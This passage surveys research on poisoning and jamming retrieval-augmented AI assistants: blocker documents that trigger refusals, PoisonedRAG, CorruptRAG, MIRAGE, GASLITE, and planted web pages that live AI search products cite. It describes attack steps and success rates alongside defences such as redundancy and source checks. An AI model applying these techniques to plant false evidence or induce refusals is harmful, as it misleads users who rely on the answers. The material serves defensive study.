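The blocker has two parts. One is a copy of the question, which gets the document retrieved. Retrieval succeeded more than 97% of the time, and the system never retrieved a blocker for other questions. The other part makes the model refuse to answer. For this part, Shafran and colleagues tried an explicit instruction, a passage written by GPT-4 Turbo, and a string of tokens found by trial and error. To find the string, software swaps one token at a time, asks the system the question again, and keeps the change that brings the response closest to the desired refusal. This took about 160 rounds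 on average, each with up to 32 new candidates, so one blocker could require up to about 5,000 queries, which a commercial service might notice.

The researchers targeted three reasons a model might give for refusing to answer: the passages contain too little information, an answer could encourage harm, or an answer would be false or misleading. They tested each reason with two retrievers and two collections, one from Wikipedia and one from the web, for a total of 12 settings per model. The table shows how often the trial-and-error blockers succeeded.

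| Model | Questions jammed, lowest to highest setting |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 58–72% |
| Llama 2 13B | 51–60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44–73% |
| Vicuna 7B | 41–54% |
| Vicuna 13B | 31–50% |
| Mistral 7B | 28–45% |

A blocker also takes a place in the top k, so with k = 5 the model receives only four other passages. To test whether losing the fifth passage caused the refusals, Shafran and colleagues removed the blocker and set k to 4. Llama 2 7B then stopped answering 10% of the questions it had answered with five passages, Mistral 5% and Vicuna 7B none. With the blocker in place, the models gave the "too little information" refusal to 60%, 44% and 44% of such questions, respectively. Most of the effect therefore came from the blocker's content.

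Adding more genuine passages weakened the attack but did not stop it. When k rose from 5 to 10, the success rate fell from 66% to 51% on Llama 2 7B and from 39% to 26% on Vicuna 7B. Using three blockers instead of one also lowered the rate on Llama 2 7B, from 66% to 46%, perhaps because the researchers had optimised each blocker separately and their effects conflicted.

Jamming can work without a hidden instruction. In a test with 20 questions on a Llama 3 model, the defence StruQ, which trains models not to follow instructions in passages, cut the success rate of instruction-based blockers from 55% to 15%, but the success rate of trial-and-error blockers went from 35% to 40%. A related defence, SecAlign, reduced both rates to 5%. A defence designed to stop hidden instructions may therefore help against other blockers, but not reliably.

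The trial-and-error blockers were easy to spot because they looked like gibberish, with an average perplexity of 291, against 16 for ordinary passages. Rewording the user's question cut the attack's success rate to 16% or less, although the system still retrieved most of the blockers. Even without an attack, rewording made the system stop answering 5% to 14% of questions, depending on the model, and start answering a similar number of others.

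Shafran and colleagues also report that models with higher safety scores were easier to jam. They compared three 7B models on DecodingTrust, a benchmark of model safety. Llama 2 7B had the best overall score, was the best at avoiding toxic text, and was the easiest to jam. Three models are too few to establish a correlation, and one of the scores was for a different version of Mistral from the one they attacked. They also found no consistent relationship on other safety benchmarks. The proposed mechanism is still plausible, because an attacker can trigger the refusals that a model is trained to give when an answer might be harmful or unfounded. *Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025) describes an attack that plants text to set off the model's safety training.

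All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers call their results on the larger ones inconclusive. Blockers made for the small models jammed at most 13% of questions on bigger systems such as GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers also built blockers directly against three commercial models, using ten questions for each, and jammed three questions on GPT-4o mini, one on GPT-4o and three on Gemini 1.5 Flash.

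Later work has made jamming harder to notice. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that produces fluent answers that commit to nothing. Asked about the origin of the song "Hotel California", for example, a jammed system discusses the song but says that accounts of its origin conflict. The attacker plants a document containing the question, a passage that leads smoothly from it, and text that creates doubt. A language model rates how useful each resulting answer is, and software revises the text until the answers are vague enough. More than 79% of the attacks produced a vague answer, while fewer than 15% led to an open refusal. The researchers point out that users would probably blame a gap in the corpus. Filters for odd text or refusal phrases did not catch the attack.

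Their main targets were again Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. They report that, in more limited tests, the documents also worked on GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku. These models are small or older by late-2026 standards, so we can't infer from the results how easily today's leading assistants could be jammed.

Such vague answers fall between omission and false evidence, because the planted text contains an invented conflict meant to make the model ignore the genuine passages. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) goes further with a passage that names the correct answer, denies it and argues for a wrong one. As in jamming, the true evidence loses its effect, but the user is left with a false belief instead of no answer.

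### Redundant evidence

In the car-seat example, hiding the regulator's notice had no effect while the maker's notice remained. An attacker who hides documents has to edit every document that could answer the question, so each extra reliable source adds work. One edit would have been enough if the corpus had held only the regulator's notice.

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested redundancy as a defence against jamming. They ran Shafran and colleagues' three kinds of blocker on standard collections, then on versions with many extra texts that contained the correct answer. On the Natural Questions collection, the extra texts cut the success rate from 85% to 3% for explicit instructions, from 87% to 5% for passages written by a language model, and from 59% to 1% for trial-and-error blockers. The blockers also reached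 the top results much less often, because the extra texts were similar to the question and competed for the same places. Redundancy gave less protection against attacks that aim to produce false answers, one of which still succeeded half the time.

These results come from collections that the researchers deliberately filled with correct texts. But a company may have only one copy of its current returns policy, and only one notice may describe a newly discovered fault in a car seat for the first few days.

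Extra copies also help only if they are independent. Ten copies of a recall notice on a wiki that anyone can edit are little safer than one, and if all ten derive from the same page, an error in that page affects them all. The copies must also rank well to prevent crowding out, because an attacker with enough pages that outscore every genuine source can fill the top k, however many genuine sources there are.

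Methods that remove near-duplicates can also remove useful redundancy. Maximal marginal relevance could treat the maker's notice as a repeat of the regulator's and replace it with the forum post. The results would be more varied, but a single edit to the regulator's notice could then remove the recall from the context. An operator who wants variety could instead limit the number of passages from each publisher, so that matching notices from separate publishers can both stay.

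### Finding what is missing

Hiding evidence is hard to detect because it leaves no bad passage to find. In the example with both notices hidden, a reviewer would see three genuine pages about the right product and an answer consistent with them. Sung and colleagues could count the lost evidence because their test collections list the relevant documents for each question. A live system has no such list for most users' questions.

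One possible defence is to run several independent retrievers and compare their results. This may help because hiding a document works better against some retrievers than others, so a document that drops out of one retriever's results may keep its place in another's. Merging the results is not enough, however, because reciprocal-rank fusion favours documents that appear on more than one list. It would be better to flag documents that only one retriever ranks highly, though many of the flags would be false alarms because retrievers often disagree even when there is no attack.

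Combining several retrievers offers less protection against crowding out, because a document that repeats the question ranks high in all of them. In Sung and colleagues' test, keyword search alone kept a relevant document in the top ten for 74.0% of SciFact questions under attack. Merging it with an older, weaker embedding method reduced this to 54.7%. The merged system also did worse without an attack, so a second retriever has to be effective as well as different from the first.

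Operators can also regularly test the system with questions whose answers they know. If the question "Has this seat been recalled?" returned the regulator's notice last week and doesn't today, someone should find out why. These tests are suited to detecting the attack by Li and colleagues, which aims to lower a document's ranking for every question on its subject, so the test need not match any particular user's wording. They are less suited to detecting jamming, because a blocker affects one question and rewording that question usually defeats the attack. A test in slightly different words would probably get the correct answer and miss the blocker. Test questions also cover only the subjects the operator thought to include.

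A system could instead report when an expected source is missing. The operator would specify that any answer about a recall must draw on the regulator's database. If the top k contained nothing from it, the system would look the product up there directly or tell the parent that it had not consulted the regulator. This rule would catch missing evidence whether it was hidden, crowded out or lost to an ordinary retrieval error. Neither Li and colleagues nor Sung and colleagues tested such a rule. It would work only where the operator can name the authoritative source in advance, which is feasible for recalls, medicine labels and legislation but much harder for a question such as which car seat is most comfortable.

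The rule would not catch jamming, since the regulator's notice is already in the context when the model declines to answer. Shafran and colleagues' k = 4 control suggests that the system could then ask the model again with one passage removed at a time. If the model answers when a particular passage is removed, the operator should examine that passage. The extra runs take time and cost money, so it makes sense to reserve them for cases where the expected sources are present but the model still refuses or gives an unusually vague answer.

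## How false evidence is retrieved and believed

A false page about the car seat can harm the parent only if the assistant retrieves it and the model then answers incorrectly. Zou and colleagues therefore require a planted passage to rank in the top k for the target question (the retrieval condition) and to make a model that reads it give the attacker's answer (the generation condition). They define the generation condition with the passage as the only context, reasoning that a passage that produces the attacker's answer by itself is more likely to do so alongside other passages.

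### Meeting both conditions with one passage

In symbols, the attacker in PoisonedRAG is looking for

**max over Γ of (1/M) · Σᵢ 1[ LLM(Qᵢ, top-k(Qᵢ, D ∪ Γ)) = Rᵢ ]**

where *Q₁* to *Q_M* are the target questions, *Rᵢ* is the false answer the attacker wants for question *Qᵢ*, *D* is the clean corpus and *Γ* is the set of planted passages. The bracket counts 1 if the model, reading the top-k passages from the poisoned corpus, gives the false answer, and 0 otherwise. The whole expression is simply the attack success rate, and the attacker wants the planted passages that make it as high as possible.

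Attackers in this setting cannot solve the problem directly, because that would require access to the model and the corpus. Zou and colleagues instead look for passages that the retriever will return and that will make the model give the false answer. These two conditions can conflict. The text most similar to a question is the question itself, but a copy of the question contains no answer. When the researchers planted bare copies, the retriever returned all of them, but the model gave the false answer only 3% of the time. They also tried strings of tokens that software had optimised to make a model give the false answer. The retriever never returned these, and the model gave the false answer 2% of the time.

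PoisonedRAG avoids the conflict between being retrieved and being believed by joining two pieces of text, one for each purpose. The attacker first has a language model write about 30 words in support of the false answer, then checks whether a model that reads only those words gives that answer. If it doesn't, the attacker asks for a new version. On average, this took fewer than three attempts. The attacker then puts the target question in front of the text, which makes it more similar to the question without weakening the claim.

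On Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google, the persuasive text alone succeeded only 69% of the time because the retriever often missed it. Putting the question in front of the text raised the rate to 97%. The copied question wasn't necessary on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one article, where the persuasive text alone succeeded every time.

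An attacker with access to the retriever's parameters can replace the copied question with words optimised for similarity to it. Copying the question worked about as well overall, and the optimised words were often gibberish.

### What the 97% measures

Zou and colleagues chose 100 questions from each of three collections and had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each. They planted five passages per question. The smallest corpus, Natural Questions, contained 2,681,468 clean passages. When Google's PaLM 2 wrote the answers, the attack succeeded on 97% of the questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS-MARCO, a collection of web documents. Across eight models, the success rate on Natural Questions ranged from 88% to 97%. All eight, which include GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, are now several generations old.

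The size of the corpus gave almost no protection, since a planted passage competes only with the few passages that closely match the question. *Towards More Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) shows that this competition can be weak. For a question about how many episodes a season of the television series *Chicago Fire* had, the highest-scoring genuine passage was a note about missing audience ratings, which scored 1.216. A planted passage that stated a false number of episodes scored 1.406.

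The planted passages also did not change the answers to any of 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted. Only 0.3% of these questions retrieved a planted passage. An operator who tested the system on a random sample of questions would probably not have noticed the attack.

But the 97% comes from an extreme case. The attacker had planted five passages, the system retrieved five, and on average 96% of the passages the model read were false. The developer had also instructed the model to answer from the passages. Under those conditions, frequent correct answers would have been surprising.

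The counting method also inflates some of the figures. The researchers counted an attack as successful whenever the false answer appeared anywhere in the response. The automatic count therefore included a GPT-4 response that John Williams wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera* in an alternate universe, but that Andrew Lloyd Webber wrote it in reality. When the researchers read the responses themselves, the attack success rate against GPT-4 on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%.

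### How many false passages it takes

A more informative test fixes how many of the five passages the model reads are false. The table gives the success rates Zou and colleagues measured for the version of the attack that copies the question.

| False passages out of five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
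| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

A single false passage changed about half of the answers, even alongside four genuine passages. An attacker therefore does not need most of the passages to be false, although each additional false passage helps.

In the car-seat example, the assistant reads three passages. Suppose an attacker plants three pages that say the maker has withdrawn the recall, and these pages score 0.88, 0.86 and 0.84 (illustrative figures). The genuine notices from the regulator (A) and the maker (B) score 0.82 and 0.78.

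| Planted pages | What the model reads | False against true on the recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | A, B and the shop page | 0 against 2 |
| One | The planted page, A and B | 1 against 2 |
| Two | Two planted pages and A | 2 against 1 |
| Three | Three planted pages | 3 against 0 |

If one of the three retrieved pages is planted, the model can still compare its claim with two official notices. With two planted pages, the false claim outnumbers the one remaining notice. With three, the context contains no official notice, so promoting the false pages has also caused the true evidence to be omitted.

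Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, object that PoisonedRAG works only when the planted passages outnumber those that support the correct answer. They consider this unrealistic because planting many passages takes more effort and is more likely to be discovered. Their attack, CorruptRAG, uses one passage per question. The passage contains the question, a statement that the correct answer is outdated, and a claim that newer data confirms the false one. In a variant, a language model rewrites the passage as connected prose so that it can also affect related questions. The attacker has to know the correct answer, which is usually easy to find.

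On Natural Questions, a single CorruptRAG passage succeeded 85% to 97% of the time, depending on the variant and the model (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini). A single PoisonedRAG passage succeeded 52% to 69% of the time in the same tests. CorruptRAG is clearly stronger, but the objection is overstated, because PoisonedRAG still worked more than half the time with one passage out of five.

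Another of their measurements helps explain this. For 50 of the questions, with no attack under way, they had a language model count how many of the top five passages supported the correct answer. For most questions, fewer than three did. The others were on the subject but did not settle the question. There may therefore be at most two passages that contradict a single false one.

So the ratio of false passages to passages that state the true answer is probably what matters, rather than the share of false passages in the context. Su and colleagues' experiments on six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3 70B, support this reading. They distinguish adversarial passages, which argue for a wrong answer, from two kinds of accurate passage. "Untouched" passages come straight from the corpus and may not contain the answer. "Guiding" passages are ones that a language model wrote to lead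 to the correct answer.

When Su and colleagues kept one adversarial passage and added increasing numbers of untouched ones, answer accuracy barely improved. Guiding passages, by contrast, consistently offset the damage, and helped most when there were many adversarial passages. The researchers suggest that the absolute number of adversarial passages matters more than their proportion. Their results also fit a simpler explanation, that most of the untouched passages had no information about the answer and so could not contradict the false evidence.

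This also explains why retrieving more passages is an unreliable remedy. On HotpotQA, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell to 41% when the system read 50 passages, five of them planted. CorruptRAG's rate hardly changed between 5 and 30 passages. Zhang and colleagues also tested adding texts stating the correct answer. This cut PoisonedRAG's rate from 69% to 14%, but CorruptRAG's only from 97% to 80%.

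The difference probably comes from what the planted passage says about the opposing evidence. PoisonedRAG's passages usually just assert a wrong answer, so each true passage contradicts them. A CorruptRAG passage gives the model a reason to discount the true passages. The claim that the recall has been withdrawn works the same way. Like the two official notices, the planted page states that there was a recall, so a model can accept all three and conclude that the recall is over. More copies of the notices would not change that. Only a newer statement from the regulator, or a check on the planted page's date and origin, would help.

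### An attacker who does not know the question

PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG both copy the target question into the planted passage. Real attackers will seldom know a question's exact wording, but when Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase the questions, PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions fell only from 97% to 87%.

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, dispense with the question altogether. Their attacker plants one document and knows nothing about the retriever, the model or what users have asked. The starting point is a genuine document, such as a medical article, that contains the fact to falsify. The attack then has three stages:

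1. A language model lists the facts in the document and imagines questions about them from six kinds of reader, among them a novice, a critic and an expert. It also rewrites the document with the chosen fact changed.
2. It works some of the imagined questions into the prose, so that the document matches many possible wordings without an obvious list of questions at the top.
3. Software scores each draft on a substitute retriever and a substitute language model. A further model compares the best and worst drafts, explains why one did better, and writes new versions, for up to 20 rounds.

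The score in the last stage gives equal weight to retrieval and persuasion, which again conflict. After the researchers began rewarding persuasion, the real retriever placed the document in the top five slightly less often (75.7% of trials, down from 80.3%), but when it did, the model repeated the false claim much more often (78.3%, up from 61.4%).

These results come from 1,000 trials on BioASQ, a collection of biomedical literature, with GPT-4o mini writing the answers. The 78.3% covers only the trials in which the retriever returned the planted document. Over all trials, the attack changed about 59% of the answers. A single PoisonedRAG document, built from the same imagined questions, changed about 39%. MIRAGE succeeded more often on a collection of news events (75% of all trials) and a collection of financial reports (about 96%).

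Counting all trials also changes the conclusion about how many passages to retrieve. The attack succeeded in about 60% of all trials whether the system read 5 passages or 20. Reading 20 looks like a partial defence only when counting just the trials that retrieved the planted document, where the success rate fell from 78.3% to 62.8%. This drop was offset because the retriever returned the planted document in 95.1% of trials instead of 75.7%.

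When Chen and colleagues raised the number of documents that gave the correct answer from one to five, each in different words, the attack's success rate fell from 78.3% to 63.0%. The retriever also returned the planted document less often. But when the model read that one false document, it usually gave the false answer, although the corpus held five documents that contradicted it. Planting five false documents against one correct one raised the success rate to 90.2%.

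The attacker does not know how the question will be worded, but it is always about the document they chose to falsify, and in the results above it is about the exact fact they changed. In a harder version of the test, one document has to mislead users about any of the facts in the original, and the attack succeeded in about 19% of all trials on BioASQ and about 16% on the news collection. An attacker is much more likely to succeed with one specific false claim than when trying to mislead users about a whole subject.

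### Why the model believes the passage

A false passage often leads a language model to answer incorrectly when it would have answered correctly without it. All six models that Su and colleagues tested scored better with no passages than with one adversarial passage. This happens partly because developers want models to defer to the passages they retrieve, as the system in Lewis and colleagues' Wikipedia test did. A model that favored its training over retrieved passages would resist planted claims, but it would also miss recent information, such as a recall issued last week.

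How far a model defers to retrieved text depends partly on its instructions. Su and colleagues added a line telling models to use their own judgement if the context seemed wrong or misleading. When the context included an adversarial passage, this line helped GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3 70B, but it could make GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B worse. They argue that scepticism helps only a model that knows enough to judge. Stronger models should therefore be better than weaker ones at resisting false claims about settled facts, but they have no such advantage with facts newer than their training.

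The content of the passage matters too. Zhang and colleagues built CorruptRAG on the assumption that models tend to favor recent information. The attack remained effective when they deleted single words such as "latest" or "outdated", so it does not depend on one trigger word. The passage as a whole still indicated that the answer had changed.

Mentioning the correct answer can also work against the attacker. In one of PoisonedRAG's failures, the planted passage claimed that in a "chemically-revised universe" the acetate ion was now called the sulfate ion, but GPT-3.5 still answered "acetate". Zou and colleagues attribute this to parametric bias, a model's tendency to favor what it learned in training. CorruptRAG also names the correct answer, but describes it as an error that newer data has corrected, which is a much more ordinary reason to revise an answer than a fictional universe.

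Chen and colleagues also tried two of their documents on GPT-5 in its reasoning mode, a much stronger model than those in the main experiments. They published the documents on a website that imitated a small news outlet and added its address to the pages the model could consult. One document contradicted a Reuters report that five passengers were injured in a plane crash in Pennsylvania. It claimed that the crash hurt two pedestrians but nobody on board. GPT-5 noticed the conflict but preferred the false page, which cited nonexistent official bulletins. It suggested that the accounts might differ because early reports were still changing.

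In the other test, GPT-5 repeated an invented legal basis for US sanctions, even though it also had the Treasury's own page. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model gave more weight to a page's content than to its source. Two chosen examples can't establish how often this happens, and OpenAI has since released stronger models, but the examples do show that a model can detect a contradiction and still resolve it wrongly. The appearance of careful sourcing misled the model. That appearance is easy to fake, and a hurried human reader might also accept it.

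### When every passage is true

So far the planted passages have been false. Suppose instead the parent asks whether the car seat is comfortable on long journeys. The corpus holds twelve honest reviews, six favourable and six critical, and the assistant reads three. A shop rewrites the titles of three favourable reviews to match the question closely. The assistant reads those three and reports that parents find the seat comfortable.

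Everything in this answer would pass a fact-check. The reviews are genuine and contain no instructions, and the summary is faithful to them. The shop only has to get these reviews retrieved, because the model meets the generation condition by summarising them accurately.

Chen and colleagues describe Topic-FlipRAG, an attack on opinions that uses a substitute retriever and a set of questions on one topic to shift the stance of the material a system retrieves. The experiments on PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG provide little evidence about this kind of harm. Zou and colleagues mention biased product recommendations as a possible aim, but they tested questions with a single factual answer and claims that are either supported or not, because success is hard to count in other cases.

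True passages can mislead models even when nobody has interfered. Su and colleagues gave their models the one genuine passage that best matched each question. The models did worse than they did without a passage, apparently because accurate but incomplete text distracted them from what they had learned in training.

An operator could compare the passages the model read with the whole corpus. In the example, three favourable reviews out of three would stand out against six out of twelve. But the corpus may also be lopsided, for instance if the shop invites only satisfied customers to write reviews. And an even split is the wrong target for a factual question. If six forum posts deny a recall that the regulator has announced, the assistant should not present the matter as open. The operator has to decide which questions call for a range of views, and similarity scores contain no information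 about that.

It is also hard to say when this becomes an attack. Shops have long put their best reviews forward, and clear titles also help honest readers. Whether the reviews support the answer may be a more useful test than the shop's motive. Three selected reviews cannot support "Parents find the seat comfortable", which is a statement about parents in general. "Three reviews praise its comfort on long journeys" would be accurate however the reviews were selected, but the parent would still not know about the six complaints.

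### Do the laboratory settings favour the attacker?

The experiments favor the attacker in several ways. The researchers put the planted text directly into the corpus, so it never had to get past a crawler, a spam filter or a moderator. The questions mostly have short factual answers, and often few of the retrieved passages support the correct answer. Chen and colleagues argue that collections of short documents such as Natural Questions make attacks look easier, because a false claim has little surrounding text to compete with. Their own results only partly support this. PoisonedRAG did poorly on the long biomedical articles but succeeded in more than 80% of all trials on the financial reports, which are also long.

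A system that searches repeatedly is harder to attack than one that searches once. Zou and colleagues tested PoisonedRAG against an agent that could run several searches and reason about the results before answering. The attack succeeded on 72% of questions from Natural Questions, 58% from HotpotQA and 52% from MS-MARCO, compared with more than 90% in the basic system. The agent was an early design, and current ones do more searching and checking, so these rates may overstate the risk today.

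Other features of the experiments also handicap the attacker. GPT-4 picked the false answers more or less at random, and some were absurd, such as diamond as the most stable mineral at the earth's surface, whereas a real attacker would choose a believable lie. The attacker in these studies also gets no feedback from the target system. Someone attacking a public assistant can ask it the question, see which pages it cites and revise the planted page until it works. The attack also requires little skill or money. When Chen and colleagues replaced the large model that rewrites their documents with one of only 4 billion parameters, the success rate among retrieved documents fell from 78% to 69%.

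These experiments assume that an attacker can get text into the corpus. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. On the web, a new page on an unknown site may never enter a search engine's index or rank high enough for an assistant to read it. Chen and colleagues bypassed this obstacle by giving their pages directly to GPT-5, and only tests on live products can show how large the obstacle is.

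## Ranking signals and planted pages in live AI search

Two studies from 2026 tested whether planted pages can get into live search indexes and outrank other pages. The researchers published invented facts online and asked commercial assistants about them.

### What decides rank

Companies that run AI search products disclose little about how they rank pages. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) write that rerankers in these products score pages for credibility as well as relevance. The ranking can draw on keyword matches, embedding similarity, page age, site reputation and the reranker's own judgement.

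An attacker can manipulate each of these signals. Repeating the words of a question helps a page rank in keyword search, and tuning its text to a particular encoder raises its similarity score. A page published just after an event looks fresh. An attacker whose new website has no reputation can post on Reddit instead and benefit from Reddit's reputation.

A trick that works on one ranking signal can still fail against a whole search product. In *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) tested nine retrievers with messages that never reached the top ten alone. When they filled the space after each message with the target question, it reached the top ten for 31% to 96% of questions, depending on the retriever. Language models that judge relevance have a similar weakness. Liu and colleagues cite work by Alaofi and colleagues, who swayed such models by stuffing a document with words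 from the query. A reranker built on a language model also judges relevance, so it may be just as easy to sway.

Repeating keywords seems less effective in ChatGPT's live search. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) compared relevant pages that the search retrieved with relevant pages that it missed. Pages stuffed with keywords had about a third the odds of retrieval of other pages, although this estimate is very uncertain. Pages with accurate technical terms, or with statistics near the top, had about twice the odds. These are correlations, so they don't prove that adding statistics to a page would get it retrieved.

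### Aiming at a whole subject

An attacker who copies a question into a page has to guess roughly what people will ask. Ben-Tov and Sharif's attack, GASLITE, aims at all the questions on a subject at once. The attacker writes a message, such as a false claim about a public figure, and software adds a string of words to it. In symbols, the software is looking for

**max over t of [ (1/n) · Σᵢ E(qᵢ) ] · E(m + t)**

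where *m* is the message, *t* is the added string, *q₁* to *qₙ* are sample questions on the subject and *E* is the encoder. The bracket is the average of the questions' embeddings, and the expression is the dot product of that average with the embedding of the planted passage. A dot product with an average equals the average of the separate dot products. The best string is therefore the one that gives the passage its highest average score across the sample questions. The attacker doesn't need to see the corpus.

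The attacker can easily calculate the ideal embedding, but then has to find text that produces it. The software starts with 100 arbitrary tokens and estimates, for each position, which replacements would raise the score. It tries the most promising ones, keeps the best and repeats this for 100 rounds. If the attacker wants to plant several passages, the software first groups the sample questions and then writes one passage for each group.

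Ben-Tov and Sharif tested three levels of knowledge on a collection of 8.8 million passages.

| What the attacker knows | Passages planted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The exact question | 1 | First place for every question tested, on all nine retrievers |
| The subject, with a sample of questions about it | 10 | Top ten for more than half of the unseen questions, on six of the nine retrievers |
| Only a broad sample of questions on all subjects | 100 | Top ten for 5% to 20% of unseen questions, on most retrievers |

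The second row is closest to what a real attacker would want. Ten passages, about one in a million of this collection, were enough to be retrieved for most questions about a chosen subject. Copying the sample questions into the passages mostly failed at this task.

Retrievers that score by dot product were more vulnerable than those that use cosine similarity. A likely reason is that increasing an embedding's magnitude can raise the dot product but not the cosine similarity.

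GASLITE is a white-box attack, so the attacker needs the retriever's parameters. It is therefore a more direct threat to assistants built on open retrievers than to the large search products, which keep their ranking models private and also use signals that GASLITE doesn't manipulate. But open retrievers are common, and one that was tested had more than 300 million downloads. The added strings usually read as gibberish, and a filter for high perplexity caught them. Adaptive versions that also optimized for fluent wording got past the filter and kept most of the attack's success rate.

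### Borrowing a site's reputation

Someone without access to the ranking model can still see which sites a product cites. In March 2026, Liu and colleagues put 120 questions to ten AI search products, six of them Chinese, and collected 17,211 citations. The share of citations going to the twenty most-cited domains ranged from 20.5% on DeepSeek to 70.8% on Wenxin. Reddit was the most-cited site on Google's AI search and on Grok, and YouTube was the most-cited on Perplexity. Some products also cited their owners' sites more than other products did. Sites belonging to Doubao's parent company, ByteDance, received 25.9% of Doubao's citations, about 13 times their share on the other products.

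Many of the favoured sites let strangers publish. The researchers tried to open accounts and post on 22 of them. On 15, the barriers to both steps were low or moderate, and 18 sites reviewed posts within minutes or showed no delay. Reddit was harder, because it requires new users to build up a record and its moderators delete a lot of posts.

To test how much the choice of site matters, Liu and colleagues wrote five pairs of matching articles about obscure travel destinations. They put one article of each pair on a site that AI search products often cited and the other on a site that they rarely or never cited. The article on the often-cited site always appeared in answers first. On the other sites, the best result came only after 20 posts, and 40 posts on a self-hosted blog received no citations within a week. These results suggest that one post on the right site can be more effective than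 dozens elsewhere, but the researchers didn't test every topic on every site, so the numbers don't establish a general ratio.

### Ten invented topics on ten products

For their main field test, Liu and colleagues invented ten harmless topics, including a snack shop, a television show, a theme park and a photography project. They published one article about each on Sohu, YouTube and CSDN, three sites that had worked well in an earlier trial. Each article contained markers, which are invented names or figures that could not have come from anywhere else. The researchers then asked all ten products three questions per topic every day for a week, which gave 2,100 responses.

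The AI search products cited a planted article in 32.4% of the responses and repeated a marker in 28.8%. Citation rates varied widely by topic. The products cited planted articles in 58% of responses about the photography project, 51% of those about the snack shop and 22% of those about a smart-home device. They cited none about an invented storage box for scented products, apparently because the search systems misread or rewrote its name.

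Doubao, Perplexity and Yuanbao cited the widest range of topics, while DeepSeek cited none of the ten. DeepSeek may still be vulnerable, because the researchers chose sites that worked well on other products, and an attacker targeting DeepSeek would choose different ones. Because the daily questions tested the same thirty articles repeatedly, the 2,100 responses give much less information about how a new topic would fare than 2,100 independent tests would.

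Removing a page did not immediately remove its effect. In a separate trial with 27 articles, the researchers deleted them all after eleven days. Doubao was still citing one of the deleted topics four days later, when the trial ended. Someone trying to correct a false page may therefore need to do more than persuade the host to take it down.

### Data voids

All ten topics were invented, so no reliable source could contradict the planted articles. This is an extreme case of a data void, a query on which little or no reliable material exists, so that one new page can dominate the results. Guerra and colleagues take the idea from Golebiewski and boyd, who studied ordinary search engines and described five ways in which voids arise:

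- **Breaking news.** People search for an event before reporters have published much about it.
- **New terms.** Someone coins a phrase, and the only pages that use it are their own.
- **Outdated terms.** Publishers have dropped an old phrase that some people still search for.
- **Fragmented concepts.** An unusual name for a familiar thing, such as "dual-proof login" for two-factor authentication, leads to different pages.
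- **Problematic queries.** A loaded question assumes something false that reliable sources have never bothered to deny.

The attacker usually also has to bring the question to people's attention. In one of the researchers' examples, someone on a parents' forum praises an invented supplement and tells others to look it up. A parent who does so feels they are checking the claim independently, but every page they can find belongs to the seller.

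Guerra and colleagues made up 56 false but harmless claims, spread across the five types. One was that small aircraft at a 2026 air show in Singapore were always red. They published one page for each claim. After 25 days, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every claim in three tones (neutral, excited and sceptical), which gave 504 responses.

The planted page appeared in 156 of the responses, or 31%. The model cited the page in 144 responses, used its content without a link in five, and only listed the link in seven. The type of site made the largest difference.

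| Where the page was | ChatGPT | Gemini | Sonar Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established site, over six years old | 38% | 78% | 52% |
| New site, submitted to Google by hand | 43% | 14% | 30% |
| New site, not submitted | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first obstacle seems to be getting into a search index, and in many cases filling in a form was enough. After that, an old site helped greatly on Gemini but not at all on ChatGPT. Each claim appeared on only one type of site, so some of the benefit on Gemini may come from the claims themselves, but it remained strong after the researchers adjusted for the type of claim and its subject area.

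How the page was written mattered much less. Of the 56 pages, 46 had statistics, citations, a summary and other features thought to attract AI search, and 10 had none. The features made no detectable difference, and the data rule out a doubling of the odds. A page probably doesn't need to be well optimised when it is the only one that addresses a question.

Claims attached to breaking news did best and conspiracy theories did worst. The researchers suggest that search engines favour recent pages and that loaded questions may set off the models' safeguards, but they did not test either explanation.

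The 31% overstates how often the models endorsed a false claim, because some responses cited the page while expressing doubt about it. Among the 149 responses that cited or used a page, 40 included a warning, for instance that no other source confirmed the claim. The remaining 109, or about 22% of all responses, gave none. The page featured in 28% of responses to sceptical questions and 34% of responses to excited ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The wording of the question had a clearer effect on warnings, which accompanied 41% of the citations and uses after sceptical questions and 16% after neutral ones.

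### When reliable sources compete

We expect a planted page to do worse when good sources cover the same question. Guerra and colleagues did not test this, and they note that a fair test would have to keep the topic the same and change only the amount of reliable coverage. One of their claims was attached to a heavily reported story, the Epstein case, and appeared in one of nine responses, but a single claim is too little evidence to support a conclusion.

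The closest thing to a comparison is an earlier trial in which Liu and colleagues planted articles about three topics on nine publishing sites. The topics were an invented engineering protocol, an invented keyboard, and the real debate over whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years, to which the researchers added invented statistics. The percentages below count only responses from the day a product first cited an article on the topic.

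| Topic | Products that cited an article | Responses with a citation | Responses with a marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented protocol | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% |
| Real debate | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% |

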